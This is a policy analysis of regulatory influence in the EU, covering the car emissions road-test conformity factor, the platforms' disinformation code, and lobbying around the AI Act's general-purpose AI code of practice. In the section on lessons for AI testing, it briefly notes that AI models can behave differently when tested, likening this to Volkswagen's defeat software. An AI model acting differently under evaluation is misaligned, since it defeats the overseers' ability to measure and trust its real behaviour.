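The officials thought even this was too generous. Misaligned signals almost always make emissions look lower than they are, so in principle the carmaker needed no allowance for them. Better checks after the drive could reduce the effect of drift. Independent errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction, so they should be combined statistically, usually by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With the top figures this gives √(6² + 3² + 15²), or about 16 mg/km, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2. The Commission later proposed that factor, although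 the papers do not show that it did this calculation.

The Commission wanted the test to start with a higher temporary factor, mainly to give carmakers time to redesign their cars. Officials had sent out a questionnaire asking what improvements were possible within two or three years. By early September they had only four replies, two from carmakers and two from parts suppliers. The companies that knew most about how quickly cars could be improved would also have to pay for the improvements.

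### What the governments asked for

Before the scandal, the large car-making countries seemed to favour a strict final limit. Germany, France, the UK and Spain were among the countries that strongly backed a strict legal reading of the 2007 regulation for the second step at the meeting on 10 September, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 49th meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015). Romania argued that the 80 mg/km limit applied only to the laboratory test, but the Commission disagreed.

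Support weakened when the committee discussed specific numbers. The minutes of the 6 October meeting, included in the European Commission's *Draft Agenda of the 50th meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015), record several reservations. Italy and Romania wanted a first step that carmakers could meet just by recalibrating existing engines. Spain and Bulgaria raised concerns about the competitiveness of European industry. The Netherlands replied that the proposed factors were technically feasible and asked for earlier dates.

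On 28 October the Commission opened with a factor of 1.6 for the first step and 1.2 for the second. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2015) had asked the committee by letter for 1.5 and then 1.0. The table lists some of the governments' requests from the European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015), with the resulting limits in mg/km in brackets.

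| Who | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Transport & Environment | 1.5 (120) | 1.0 (80) |
| Commission's proposal | 1.6 (128) | 1.2 (96) |
| Denmark | 1.4 (112) | 1.18 (94) |
| France | below 2 (160) | 1.4 to 1.6 (112 to 128) |
| UK | 2.2 (176) | no figure |
| Spain | 2.3 (184) | 1.6 (128) |
| Sweden | 2.5 (200) | 1.2 (96) |
| Italy | about 3, would accept 2.5 (200) | 1.4 (112) |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 (216) | 1.7 (136) |
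| Romania | 2.8 (224) | 1.8 (144) |
| Bulgaria | 3 (240) | no figure |
| Germany | higher than proposed, no figure | no figure |
| **Adopted** | **2.1 (168)** | **1.5 (120)** |

Thirteen governments named a figure for the first step, and the median was 2.5. Several others, including Ireland, Portugal, Malta and Cyprus, supported the Commission.

Countries with large car factories mostly wanted a looser limit, but this doesn't explain every position. Denmark asked for the lowest first-step factor and Bulgaria for the highest, though neither makes many cars. Some governments also gave reasons unrelated to jobs. Romania argued that the stricter option would reduce total pollution only slightly more than a looser one. The UK said the Commission's calculations had left out a NOx-removal technology already used in over half the European market.

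What the carmakers wanted is much harder to establish. The minutes record only governments' statements and include no figure from a carmaker. According to the European Parliament's inquiry, industry supported the two-step compromise. Zemo Partnership's *EU experts agree Real Driving Emissions approach to start in 2017* relays a press report, based on EU sources, of heavy lobbying by the car industry and by governments including those of the UK, Germany, France and Spain.

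A government's public position is also not a reliable guide to what it asked for in committee. Agence Europe's *Member states have week to agree on 2nd RDE package* reported that the industry commissioner had named Germany among the supporters of the Commission's proposal, but in the committee Germany asked for a higher factor.

### How the same number failed and then passed

After hearing the governments, the chairman suggested a factor of 2.1 for the first step and 1.5 for the second. Most governments thought this too strict, and it did not get a majority. The Commission then proposed keeping 2.1 for the first step but changing the second to 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, to be reviewed every year. The committee approved this, although both versions of the second step allowed a car to emit 120 mg/km.

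The European Commission's minutes do not record why governments changed their minds, but the second offer contained several other concessions. Carmakers would have to tell the authorities how their emission controls worked, and a new clause kept that information confidential, as Italy had asked earlier in the meeting. The Commission also restored "transfer functions", a possible way of adjusting the limit to driving conditions, to the binding text, as Germany, Italy, Romania and the UK had wanted. Heavier vans got an extra year. The first step would cover all newly registered cars from September 2019, a year later than the Commission had proposed.

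The extra 0.5 was called a measurement tolerance, which implied that it covered instrument error. It allowed another 40 mg/km, but the officials' worst-case estimate seven weeks earlier had been 25 mg/km. At least 15 mg/km of the tolerance therefore had no basis in that estimate. Most of the experts who gave evidence to the European Parliament's inquiry thought the temporary factor of 2.1 was unnecessarily high, since many cars already on sale could meet a factor of about 1.5.

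The Netherlands was reportedly the only country to oppose the deal. According to Zemo Partnership, the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, defended it as a significant reduction from the existing gap between laboratory and road emissions, which averaged 400%. She had a point, because the deal was much better for the environmental side than having no road limit, even though it allowed 40 mg/km more than the Commission's draft in the first step and 24 mg/km more in the second.

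### Parliament, the courts and the later factor

The committee had voted under an older committee procedure that gave Parliament a veto, which it does not have over today's implementing acts. In February 2016, 317 members voted for a veto and 323 voted against. A veto needed a majority of all 751 members, or 376 votes, so it fell 59 votes short. The Commission adopted the regulation that April, according to a chronology from Bienkowska.

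Parliament's legal affairs committee had argued that the Commission was exceeding its powers. Paris, Brussels and Madrid made the same argument in court and won in December 2018. The Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 limits for the road test, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (2018). DW reported that the Commission had said it was only allowing for statistical and technical uncertainties, but the court held that limits of 168 and 120 mg/km were too high.

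The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case without deciding whether the limits were lawful. The cities had argued that the regulation would stop them restricting traffic according to vehicles' emissions, as Climate Case Chart's *Ville de Paris and Others v European Commission* explains. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation did not directly concern them, so they had no right to challenge it. Member states and Parliament do not need to show direct concern, but cities, charities and residents do. A company usually has an obvious right to challenge a rule that is too strict, but there may be nobody outside government who can challenge one that is too lax.

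The factor still fell in the following years. Parliament recommended reducing it in 2017, as the European Commission (2017) noted in its formal response. By January 2020 the Commission was asking the legislature to write a factor of 1.43, or 114 mg/km, into the 2007 regulation, and Agence Europe reported that Parliament's environment committee was divided over it. A 2023 Commission regulation cut the factor to 1.1, or 88 mg/km, for new models from that September. Better instruments explain part of the fall, as the officials had predicted in 2015. The annual review probably also contributed, because it required the Commission to keep justifying the tolerance.

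### How often committees reject a draft

The long argument over the emissions test would barely show in the official statistics. The European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) counts 2,039 opinions from 334 committees that year. More than 97% of the votes were positive. Only one opinion was negative, on the labelling of two food ingredients (cyclodextrins), and the Commission withdrew that draft. In 31 cases the committee reached no opinion. The Commission sent 22 drafts to the appeal committee, 21 of them on health and food safety. The appeal committee reached no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted all 22.

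The pattern continued in 2024, at least in the policy areas listed first in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Agriculture committees gave 84 positive opinions and no negative ones, and failed to reach an opinion twice. Climate committees gave 20 positive opinions and had no other result. *How Consensual Is Comitology?* (Dehousse et al., 2014) also found that agreement was the norm in committee votes.

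These numbers could mean that the committees are weak. Delegates may approve drafts they have had no time to study, or may see little point in resisting when the Commission can often go ahead without their support. The numbers could also mean that the committees are strong enough to make the Commission change its drafts before it calls a vote. The emissions test fits the second explanation, since it would count in the statistics as one positive opinion even though the committee had raised the second-step margin from 16 to 40 mg/km.

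Outsiders would need the successive drafts and each country's position to tell the two apart, and they rarely have both. The Commission published only 73 draft implementing acts for public comment in 2023, about one for every 26 it adopted. It has also refused to release documents that show how individual countries voted. In June 2023 the EU's General Court annulled one such refusal because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed, according to its own report.

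Jens Blom-Hansen and Gijs Jan Brandsma surveyed Danish and Dutch delegates, who are national civil servants, for *The EU Comitology System* (2009). They found both bargaining over national interests and joint problem-solving. The 2015 meetings had some of each. A serious discussion of instrument error was followed by bargaining, and the final number was based only slightly on that discussion.

### Was it capture?

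Carpenter and Moss's first condition for proving capture is an account of the public interest. This case meets it more easily than most, because elected legislators had already chosen a limit of 80 mg/km and required cars to meet it in normal use. The second condition, a shift towards industry's interest, also seems to hold. Between the Commission's opening proposal and the vote, the emissions permitted in the first step rose by 31% and those in the second by 25%, and the final tolerance was larger than the officials' worst case.

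The third condition is that industry brought the shift about. The evidence for governments' role is good, but the evidence for companies' role is thin. The minutes show that governments asked for higher factors before the text changed, but not why they asked. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded that the factors had been adapted to demands from member states and carmakers "without technical justification". The politicians on the inquiry heard many witnesses and examined internal documents, so their finding deserves some weight, but it does not establish that a particular company's request persuaded a particular government. A minister may protect a car factory because its owner lobbied or because thousands of voters work there.

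Industry influence through national governments is the likely explanation, though this evidence does not prove it. If the influence amounted to capture, it was weak capture, because the road test still made the rules much stricter than before. Even critics of the factor welcomed the test itself.

### What carries over to testing AI models

Tests of AI models also need tolerances. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards when a model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task, and a model succeeds in 20 out of 100. Because of chance variation, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Someone has to decide whether the developer must act at a measured 20%, or only when the result is clearly above it. This is again a choice between the manufacturer's risk and the regulator's risk. It is easy to present as a statistical question, but it is about who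 should bear the consequences of a mistake.

Errors in AI tests may also be biased in one direction, as the errors from misaligned signals were. Testers who use poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools usually underestimate what a model can do. A tolerance in the developer's favour would add to that error.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the pass mark. The road test counted only certain kinds of driving, and the Dutch delegate complained that the proposed limits on driving style would exclude most trips in the Netherlands. For an AI model, these conditions include how much time testers have and whether they can switch off its safeguards. A company that gets the conditions relaxed may not need to change the pass mark. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and made the car behave differently on the road. AI models can also behave differently when tested,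 even if nobody designed them to.

The biggest difference from AI is that everyone in the car dispute agreed on what they were measuring, which was milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Independent groups could put instruments on an ordinary car and check. This made it possible to say that a tolerance of 40 mg/km exceeded a worst case of 25 mg/km. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon, and outsiders may have no access to a model before its release. Article 55 of the AI Act also contains no number like 80 mg/km, so a critic could not show by simple multiplication that a lax testing rule had relaxed the law.

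The politics would also differ, because many EU governments had car factories to protect but few have a developer of frontier models. A provider could not count on the support that carmakers had in the committee, although governments may still want to attract AI investment or avoid a trade dispute with the United States.

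## The EU disinformation code: commitments written by the platforms

Online platforms wrote the first version of the EU's code of practice on disinformation themselves, whereas carmakers had to influence the emissions test through national governments. The disinformation code is the closest precedent for the AI Act's code of practice, because in both cases large technology companies make voluntary commitments that help show they comply with a law. The law behind the disinformation code did not yet exist in 2018, and the companies cut back their commitments as that law began to apply to them.

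### What the platforms wrote in 2018

The European Commission convened a forum to produce the code and split it into two groups. According to the Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), a working group of major platforms and advertising associations drafted the text, while a "sounding board" of people from the media, universities and civil society gave advice. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations signed in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

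The 15 commitments covered advertising on disinformation sites, political advertising, fake accounts, help for users and access for researchers. Many of them gave the companies wide discretion. The companies agreed in the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* to disclose political advertising, "which could include actual sponsor identity and amounts spent". For ads about issues such as health or the environment, they promised only "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosure. Each company also chose which commitments applied to it, and Twitter left out two.

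*The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-called Code of Practice* (2018) criticized the code for having "no clear and meaningful commitments" and "no measurable objectives", which made it impossible to monitor progress. It concluded that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice at all. The board had no power to block the text, and the Commission published it two days later alongside the opinion.

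The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also found the commitments unclear. It further argued that the Commission was pushing companies to follow its implicit wishes in order to avoid harsher regulation, with no room for protecting fundamental freedoms. This objection is serious because much disinformation is legal. The signatories had included a clause under which neither government pressure nor their own policies should lead them to delete lawful content solely because someone thinks it is false. A loose commitment may therefore protect speech as well as profits, and the public interest is much harder to define here than it was for a limit on exhaust fumes.

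The European Commission reported that the signatories considered a loose notion of performance indicators necessary because their business models differed, and the code adopted one. The Commission had wanted the code to restrict the targeting of political ads, but the companies promised only to help people understand why they were seeing an ad. Facebook later argued that any limits on targeting should be industry-wide and come from regulation. A company that restricts targeting alone may well lose advertisers to its rivals, but the code was industry-wide and Facebook had helped to write it.

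### Numbers that were hard to interpret

Before the 2019 European elections, the code led the main platforms to label political ads in the EU and put them in searchable libraries for the first time. Facebook alone ran about 444,000 such ads between March and September.

The weaknesses that the European Commission found in 2020 closely matched the code's loose wording. Platforms disclosed sponsors, spending and targeting inconsistently, and only Facebook had defined issue-based advertising. The signatories had promised to appoint an independent organisation to review their annual reports but never managed to. The only penalty for breaking a commitment was expulsion, which depended on the signatories' willingness to expel a fellow member.

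Companies reported large numbers that were hard to interpret. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. A rise in that number could mean that Facebook had become better at detecting fake accounts or that there were more of them. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and programmes, criticised this kind of reporting because the Commission could not verify the data and the companies gave too little context for anyone to judge their results.

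The auditors cited examples from the pandemic. Google reported blocking or removing over 82.5 million ads related to COVID-19 in eight months, while Twitter said it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. Twitter may have had unusually little misinformation in its ads, or it may not have searched thoroughly. The auditors concluded that the platforms were not being held accountable.

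A consultancy working for the Commission had proposed that researchers recruit representative samples of people in each country, with their consent, and record how often they came across disinformation. This would measure the problem itself instead of the companies' activity. At the time of the audit, the Commission had not given signatories a new reporting template or better indicators.

### The 2022 rewrite

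The Commission became stricter before the second version of the code. In guidance on strengthening it, the European Commission (2021) wrote that companies should, as a rule, accept every commitment that applied to their services and publicly justify any refusal. The Commission also pointed to the Digital Services Act (DSA), then a proposal, which would require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services.

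The new code appeared in June 2022 with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures (Pingen, 2022, *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Fact-checkers and civil society groups took part in the revision this time. Signatories now had to report specific information, such as how many ads they had removed in each member state, which partly met the sounding board's complaint.

But the European Commission said that signatories decided which commitments to accept, and that it did not endorse the code, although it thought the text as a whole met its expectations. The platforms' services each signed up to about 77 of the 132 available measures on average, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* by Democracy Reporting International, which signed the code itself in 2023. The total of 132 includes four commitments that the group treated as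 measures.

Independent reviews found large gaps even in what companies had agreed to report. Nine academics examined the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and judged 55% of the answers to requests for qualitative information missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of the same reports, found that the platforms had only partly complied.

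The reports did not improve enough to satisfy later reviewers. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed eight commitments for the first half of 2024. It found a "clear gap" between what platforms had promised and what they could show, according to Euronews (Desmarais, 2025). These studies mostly assessed the quality of the companies' reporting, which can differ from the effectiveness of their work.

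### Withdrawals before the audits began

Twitter, now called X, left the code in 2023. To leave, a signatory only has to notify the code's task force. X remained subject to the DSA as a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The other large platforms stayed but cut their commitments. The Commission was preparing to recognise the code under the DSA, and recognition would subject the largest platforms' commitments to an annual independent audit. The signatories had amended the text in October 2024, and the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) sets out how they could revise their subscriptions before recognition. The Commission published the revised lists in January 2025. The totals below are sums of Democracy Reporting International's counts for each company's services.

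| Company | Measures, 2022 | Measures, 2025 | Change | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3 services) | 223 | 101 | −55% | Fact-checking out of proportion to the risk; terms too vague to audit |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | No political ads on the platform |
| Google (3 services) | 216 | 155 | −28% | Fact-checking not relevant or practicable; no political ads |
| Meta (4 services) | 292 | 253 | −13% | Most fact-checking measures kept, but under review |

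Total subscriptions fell by 31%, and those on fact-checking fell by 64%. The code itself went from 44 commitments to 43, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. Nearly all of the change was therefore in the subscriptions rather than the text.

Some of the reasons platforms gave for dropping commitments were weak. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which is almost the same wording the code uses for commitments a signatory may drop. Google said it offered users other tools for judging accuracy, but didn't name them in its subscription document. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said fact-checking was disproportionate to its risks. Yet LinkedIn had rated election-related risks "high" in its own risk assessment and listed work with outside fact-checkers among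 its safeguards.

LinkedIn complained of "auditing challenges", saying that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. Vague wording suits a company when nobody checks compliance, but it becomes a risk once an auditor has to decide what the words mean. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code's reporting requirements made it easier to audit than the DSA's own broad duties.

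On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States, arguing that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta should return to free expression. Meta planned to replace the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) objected in its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that research supports fact-checking labels and that Community Notes are not an effective alternative. The network's members have a financial interest, since the code calls for platforms to pay fact-checkers fairly.

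The 31% figure probably overstates what users lost. All the platforms dropped a commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers seeking data, but the DSA now has its own rules on researchers' access. The fact-checkers' network EFCSN also wrote in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before abandoning them. But many of the remaining subscriptions concern how the code is run and do little about disinformation directly.

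### The code under the Digital Services Act

The code has formed part of the DSA framework since 1 July 2025. The European Commission treats it as a benchmark for compliance and says full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. But a senior EU official told Euronews (2025) that signing does not "presume innocence". In March 2026 the Commission announced the first reports since the code joined the framework, which covered the second half of 2025.

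It is too early to say whether audits have made the remaining commitments more effective. The Commission has started to use its DSA powers and has fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. But no decision so far appears to depend on a platform's refusal of the disinformation code. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that child safety dominates the platforms' 2026 risk reports and audits.

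One of those audits shows how a voluntary text can gain some force. Pornhub again refused EU officials' calls for site-wide age verification, saying it would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor could likewise rate a platform non-compliant for offering a weak substitute for fact-checking. But Pornhub did not change its policy after the first bad rating, so an audit may achieve little unless the Commission acts on it.

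### When a threat to leave is credible

A company that can refuse a voluntary code has bargaining power over the people drafting it, even if it never mentions leaving. How much power it has depends on what would happen to the company outside the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commitment would cost a platform €20 million a year. If the platform refused to sign, it could spend €5 million on its own safeguards and run a 2% risk of a €500 million fine (an expected cost of €10 million). Refusing would cost €15 million, so the platform would refuse. Drafters who want its signature have to bring the cost of the commitment below €15 million, and they may do this even if the platform never lobbies them.

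If the regulator became stricter and the risk of a fine rose to 4%, refusing would cost €25 million and the platform would sign. But if audits then added €6 million to the cost of signing, it would refuse again. The example assumes that signing removes the risk of a fine, which overstates the benefit of signing. The withdrawals of early 2025 fit this pattern, since the companies knew that audits were coming while the penalty for staying outside the code remained uncertain.

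In 2018 a company that did not sign the code risked mainly bad publicity and the possibility of stricter laws later. The DSA increased the risk by introducing fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Democracy Reporting International reads it as requiring platforms that reject a commitment to show that their alternative works at least as well. That test would be demanding if the Commission applied it, but platforms would risk very little by leaving if the Commission accepts a short explanation like Google's.

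One company's exit can also weaken the others' commitment. European media regulators warned in 2020 that signatories bore costs their competitors avoided, and that people spreading disinformation might move to platforms outside the code. In 2025, TikTok agreed to keep certain fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same. If Meta drops fact-checking in Europe, TikTok can drop those measures without breaking its commitment.

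The EU's separate code on illegal hate speech suggests that audits alone do not drive companies away. X, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have all stayed in that code, according to the European Commission, although their commitments there are also audited annually. One likely reason is that platforms already have legal duties to deal with illegal content, so leaving would save them less. The hate speech code may also be cheaper to follow.

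Providers of systemic-risk models are in a position closer to the hate speech case, because Article 55 of the AI Act applies to them whether or not they sign the Act's code. A provider's threat to refuse should therefore give it less leverage than Facebook's did in 2018. But if the Commission accepts weak alternatives from providers that don't sign, the drafters of future versions will again have to limit the commitments to what companies are willing to sign.

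## The general-purpose AI code: who had access to the drafters

The AI Office had thirteen independent experts write the AI Act's code of practice, rather than the companies that sign it. Platforms had drafted the 2018 disinformation code themselves. The experts took comments from about 1,000 participants between September 2024 and July 2025, but providers of general-purpose AI models had more direct contact with the experts than campaigners, authors or academics did.

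### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office invited applications at the end of July 2024, just before the Act entered into force. Model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, while civil society groups needed a presence there and a legitimate interest in the subject. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

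The thirteen experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside a company. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first draft had 36 pages, and the second, published only five weeks later, had 66. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

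The chairs were unpaid, and most worked at universities or research organisations outside the EU. Unlike a committee writing a harmonised standard, they didn't need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. The AI Office ran the process, gave them legal advice and had them sign a declaration. Until July 2030, the declaration bars them from disclosing details of the drafting, including which arguments changed the text, without the Office's written approval.

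| Who | How they could reach the drafters |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Written comments, plenaries and working group meetings, plus their own workshops in each drafting round |
| Civil society, rights holders, academics, other companies | Written comments, plenaries and working group meetings; one civil society workshop, after the third draft |
| Member states | The AI Board and its subgroup on general-purpose AI, which met the chairs |
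| European Parliament | Meetings with the AI Office and the chairs |
| Public bodies from around the world that work on AI risk | Observer seats at the plenary |

The chairs could also hold private meetings with anyone who asked for one.

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. In Libgober's study of US banking rules, this kind of early contact seemed to benefit those who had it. Everyone else also had one early opportunity, a written consultation that drew more than 430 responses. But people who respond in writing can't reply when a drafter raises a doubt.

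### What the campaign groups found

The most detailed account of unequal access is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in April 2025. The groups interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments.

They reported that nearly 400 organisations had taken part. Only a little over 30 were on the list for the provider workshops, and 15 of those were US companies. The AI Office had committed to sharing the workshop minutes, but participants said they never received any.

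For the other 350 or so organisations, most live contact took place in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through the online tool Slido and could vote for each other's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said there was no chat function and that participants could only react with emojis. The European Commission says participants could comment during the meetings. Both descriptions may be partly right, because participants could apply for speaking slots. However, the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

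Letting participants vote on questions is a reasonable way to run a call with hundreds of people, but it favours the largest group's concerns. Suppose 60 organisations in a working group care mainly about discrimination, and four want to know how long outside testers need with a model. The testing question may never reach the top ten, even if the drafters would have learned more from it.

Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, asked for a list of individual participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Eunews reported that Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the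 process in early April 2025.

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying ran the investigation, and they chose whom to interview and what to quote. Still, some witnesses spoke under their own names, and one organisation confirmed its part in the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Their testimony is good evidence of how the meetings worked for the people on the call, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the provider workshops, which these witnesses did not attend.

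The lobby papers are better evidence of what companies wanted. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional, which suggests that they coordinated or copied from the same source. The third draft made the checks optional, but this doesn't prove that the papers persuaded the chairs, who may have had their own legal reasons for the change.

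A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission could have defended giving providers this extra access rather than denying that it favoured them.

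### The consultants who handled the comments

MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported early on that the AI Office would also hire external consultants to manage the drafting process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while work on the code was under way. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. These members pay €15,000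 to €30,000 a year and may give input on its research priorities.

How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafting. These tasks could affect the text even though none of them is drafting. A chair with a few weeks to read hundreds of submissions may rely on the summaries, and an objection left out of them may have little chance of changing the text.

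There is no public evidence that any summary was slanted. Comparing the summaries with the original comments would be one way to check, and the Commission holds well over a thousand submissions from the consultation and drafting rounds. When a researcher requested a large set of documents about the process in December 2025, the Commission first asked them to cut the request to 15 documents.

In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the groups argued the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest, and that the Commission's own tender had said bidders "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that could harm their work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said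 that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, although they could be a political problem.

The Commission did not answer the groups' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not respond.

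The European Ombudsman had dealt with similar problems before, warning in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a vested interest in the market they advise on. In a later case, about a 2022 contract for a study of merger decisions, the Ombudsman was encouraged by changes the Commission had made but said it would keep monitoring the Commission's handling of such conflicts. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the code. The complaint is also not among the three open inquiries on AI that the Ombudsman listed in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

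### The companies' complaints and the case for talking to them

Companies also thought the process was unfair. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations were on the list for the provider workshops. The campaign groups were comparing how much time each participant had with the drafters. A small minority with its own meetings can easily have more influence than a large majority that submits questions through a voting tool.

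*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in Germany's lobby register, goes further than Google. It warns of overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous rules" and describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That description is misleading, because the groups were led by thirteen experts whom the AI Office had chosen for their independence, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance.

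CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, made more specific complaints the day the second draft appeared. It wrote in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that participants had only 10 days to review the first draft, and that the chairs then had two weeks to process hundreds of responses. The 10 days may be working days, since the Commission promised two weeks for comments. The association also said the second draft revived ideas that lawmakers had rejected while negotiating the Act, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller developers.

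That last argument has merit, because unelected experts should not reintroduce a duty that the legislature voted down, even a useful one. But the AI Act leaves the methods of risk assessment to the code, so the code need not exclude every idea that is missing from the Act.

The European Writers' Council also called the procedure rushed in a private complaint to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. A rushed procedure is harder on groups with few staff. Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, while a large developer can assign a specialist to each chapter.

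There are good arguments for giving providers separate meetings. The duties bind only providers, and only providers can sign the code. A drafter who wants to know whether a security measure is feasible will learn more from a provider's engineer than from a plenary of hundreds of people. Article 56 of the Act also gives providers the stronger role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society although the Act did not require it to.

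None of these arguments is a reason to withhold the minutes. If a provider tells the chairs that a test would take six months, outside experts can't challenge the claim unless they hear about it. The AI Office could have published a summary without the trade secrets, and it had promised transparency about these discussions.

### The months without a public draft

The last scheduled open plenary was on 28 March 2025, and participants sent their final comments around then. The chairs finished the text over the next three months without publishing another draft. The US government was also lobbying by this stage, and in April its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. The mission called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Corporate Europe Observatory.

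Some companies apparently remained in contact with the Commission during these months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a policy organisation. They may well have known people close to the talks, but their opinion article names no witness to the meetings. If the claim is true, it is more serious than the complaint about workshops, because only those companies could respond to the wording that mattered most.

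Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act lobbied in the other direction. In March they warned the Commission against diluting the code under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). After publication, lead members called the final text a compromise that kept core protections despite intense lobbying. The US mission did not get a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply on schedule in August 2025.

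These overlapping campaigns make it hard to credit any change from this period to one actor. Companies and the US government asked for similar things, and the Commission had its own reasons to agree, because it had promised to make European industry more competitive. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen had already said the code would not create "any extra burden".

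### What a signature was worth

The chairs could write whatever they liked, but the code would have been nearly useless if no major provider signed it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," and thought the drafters would therefore concede just enough to win signatures. CCIA Europe had warned in December 2024 that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" without major improvements.

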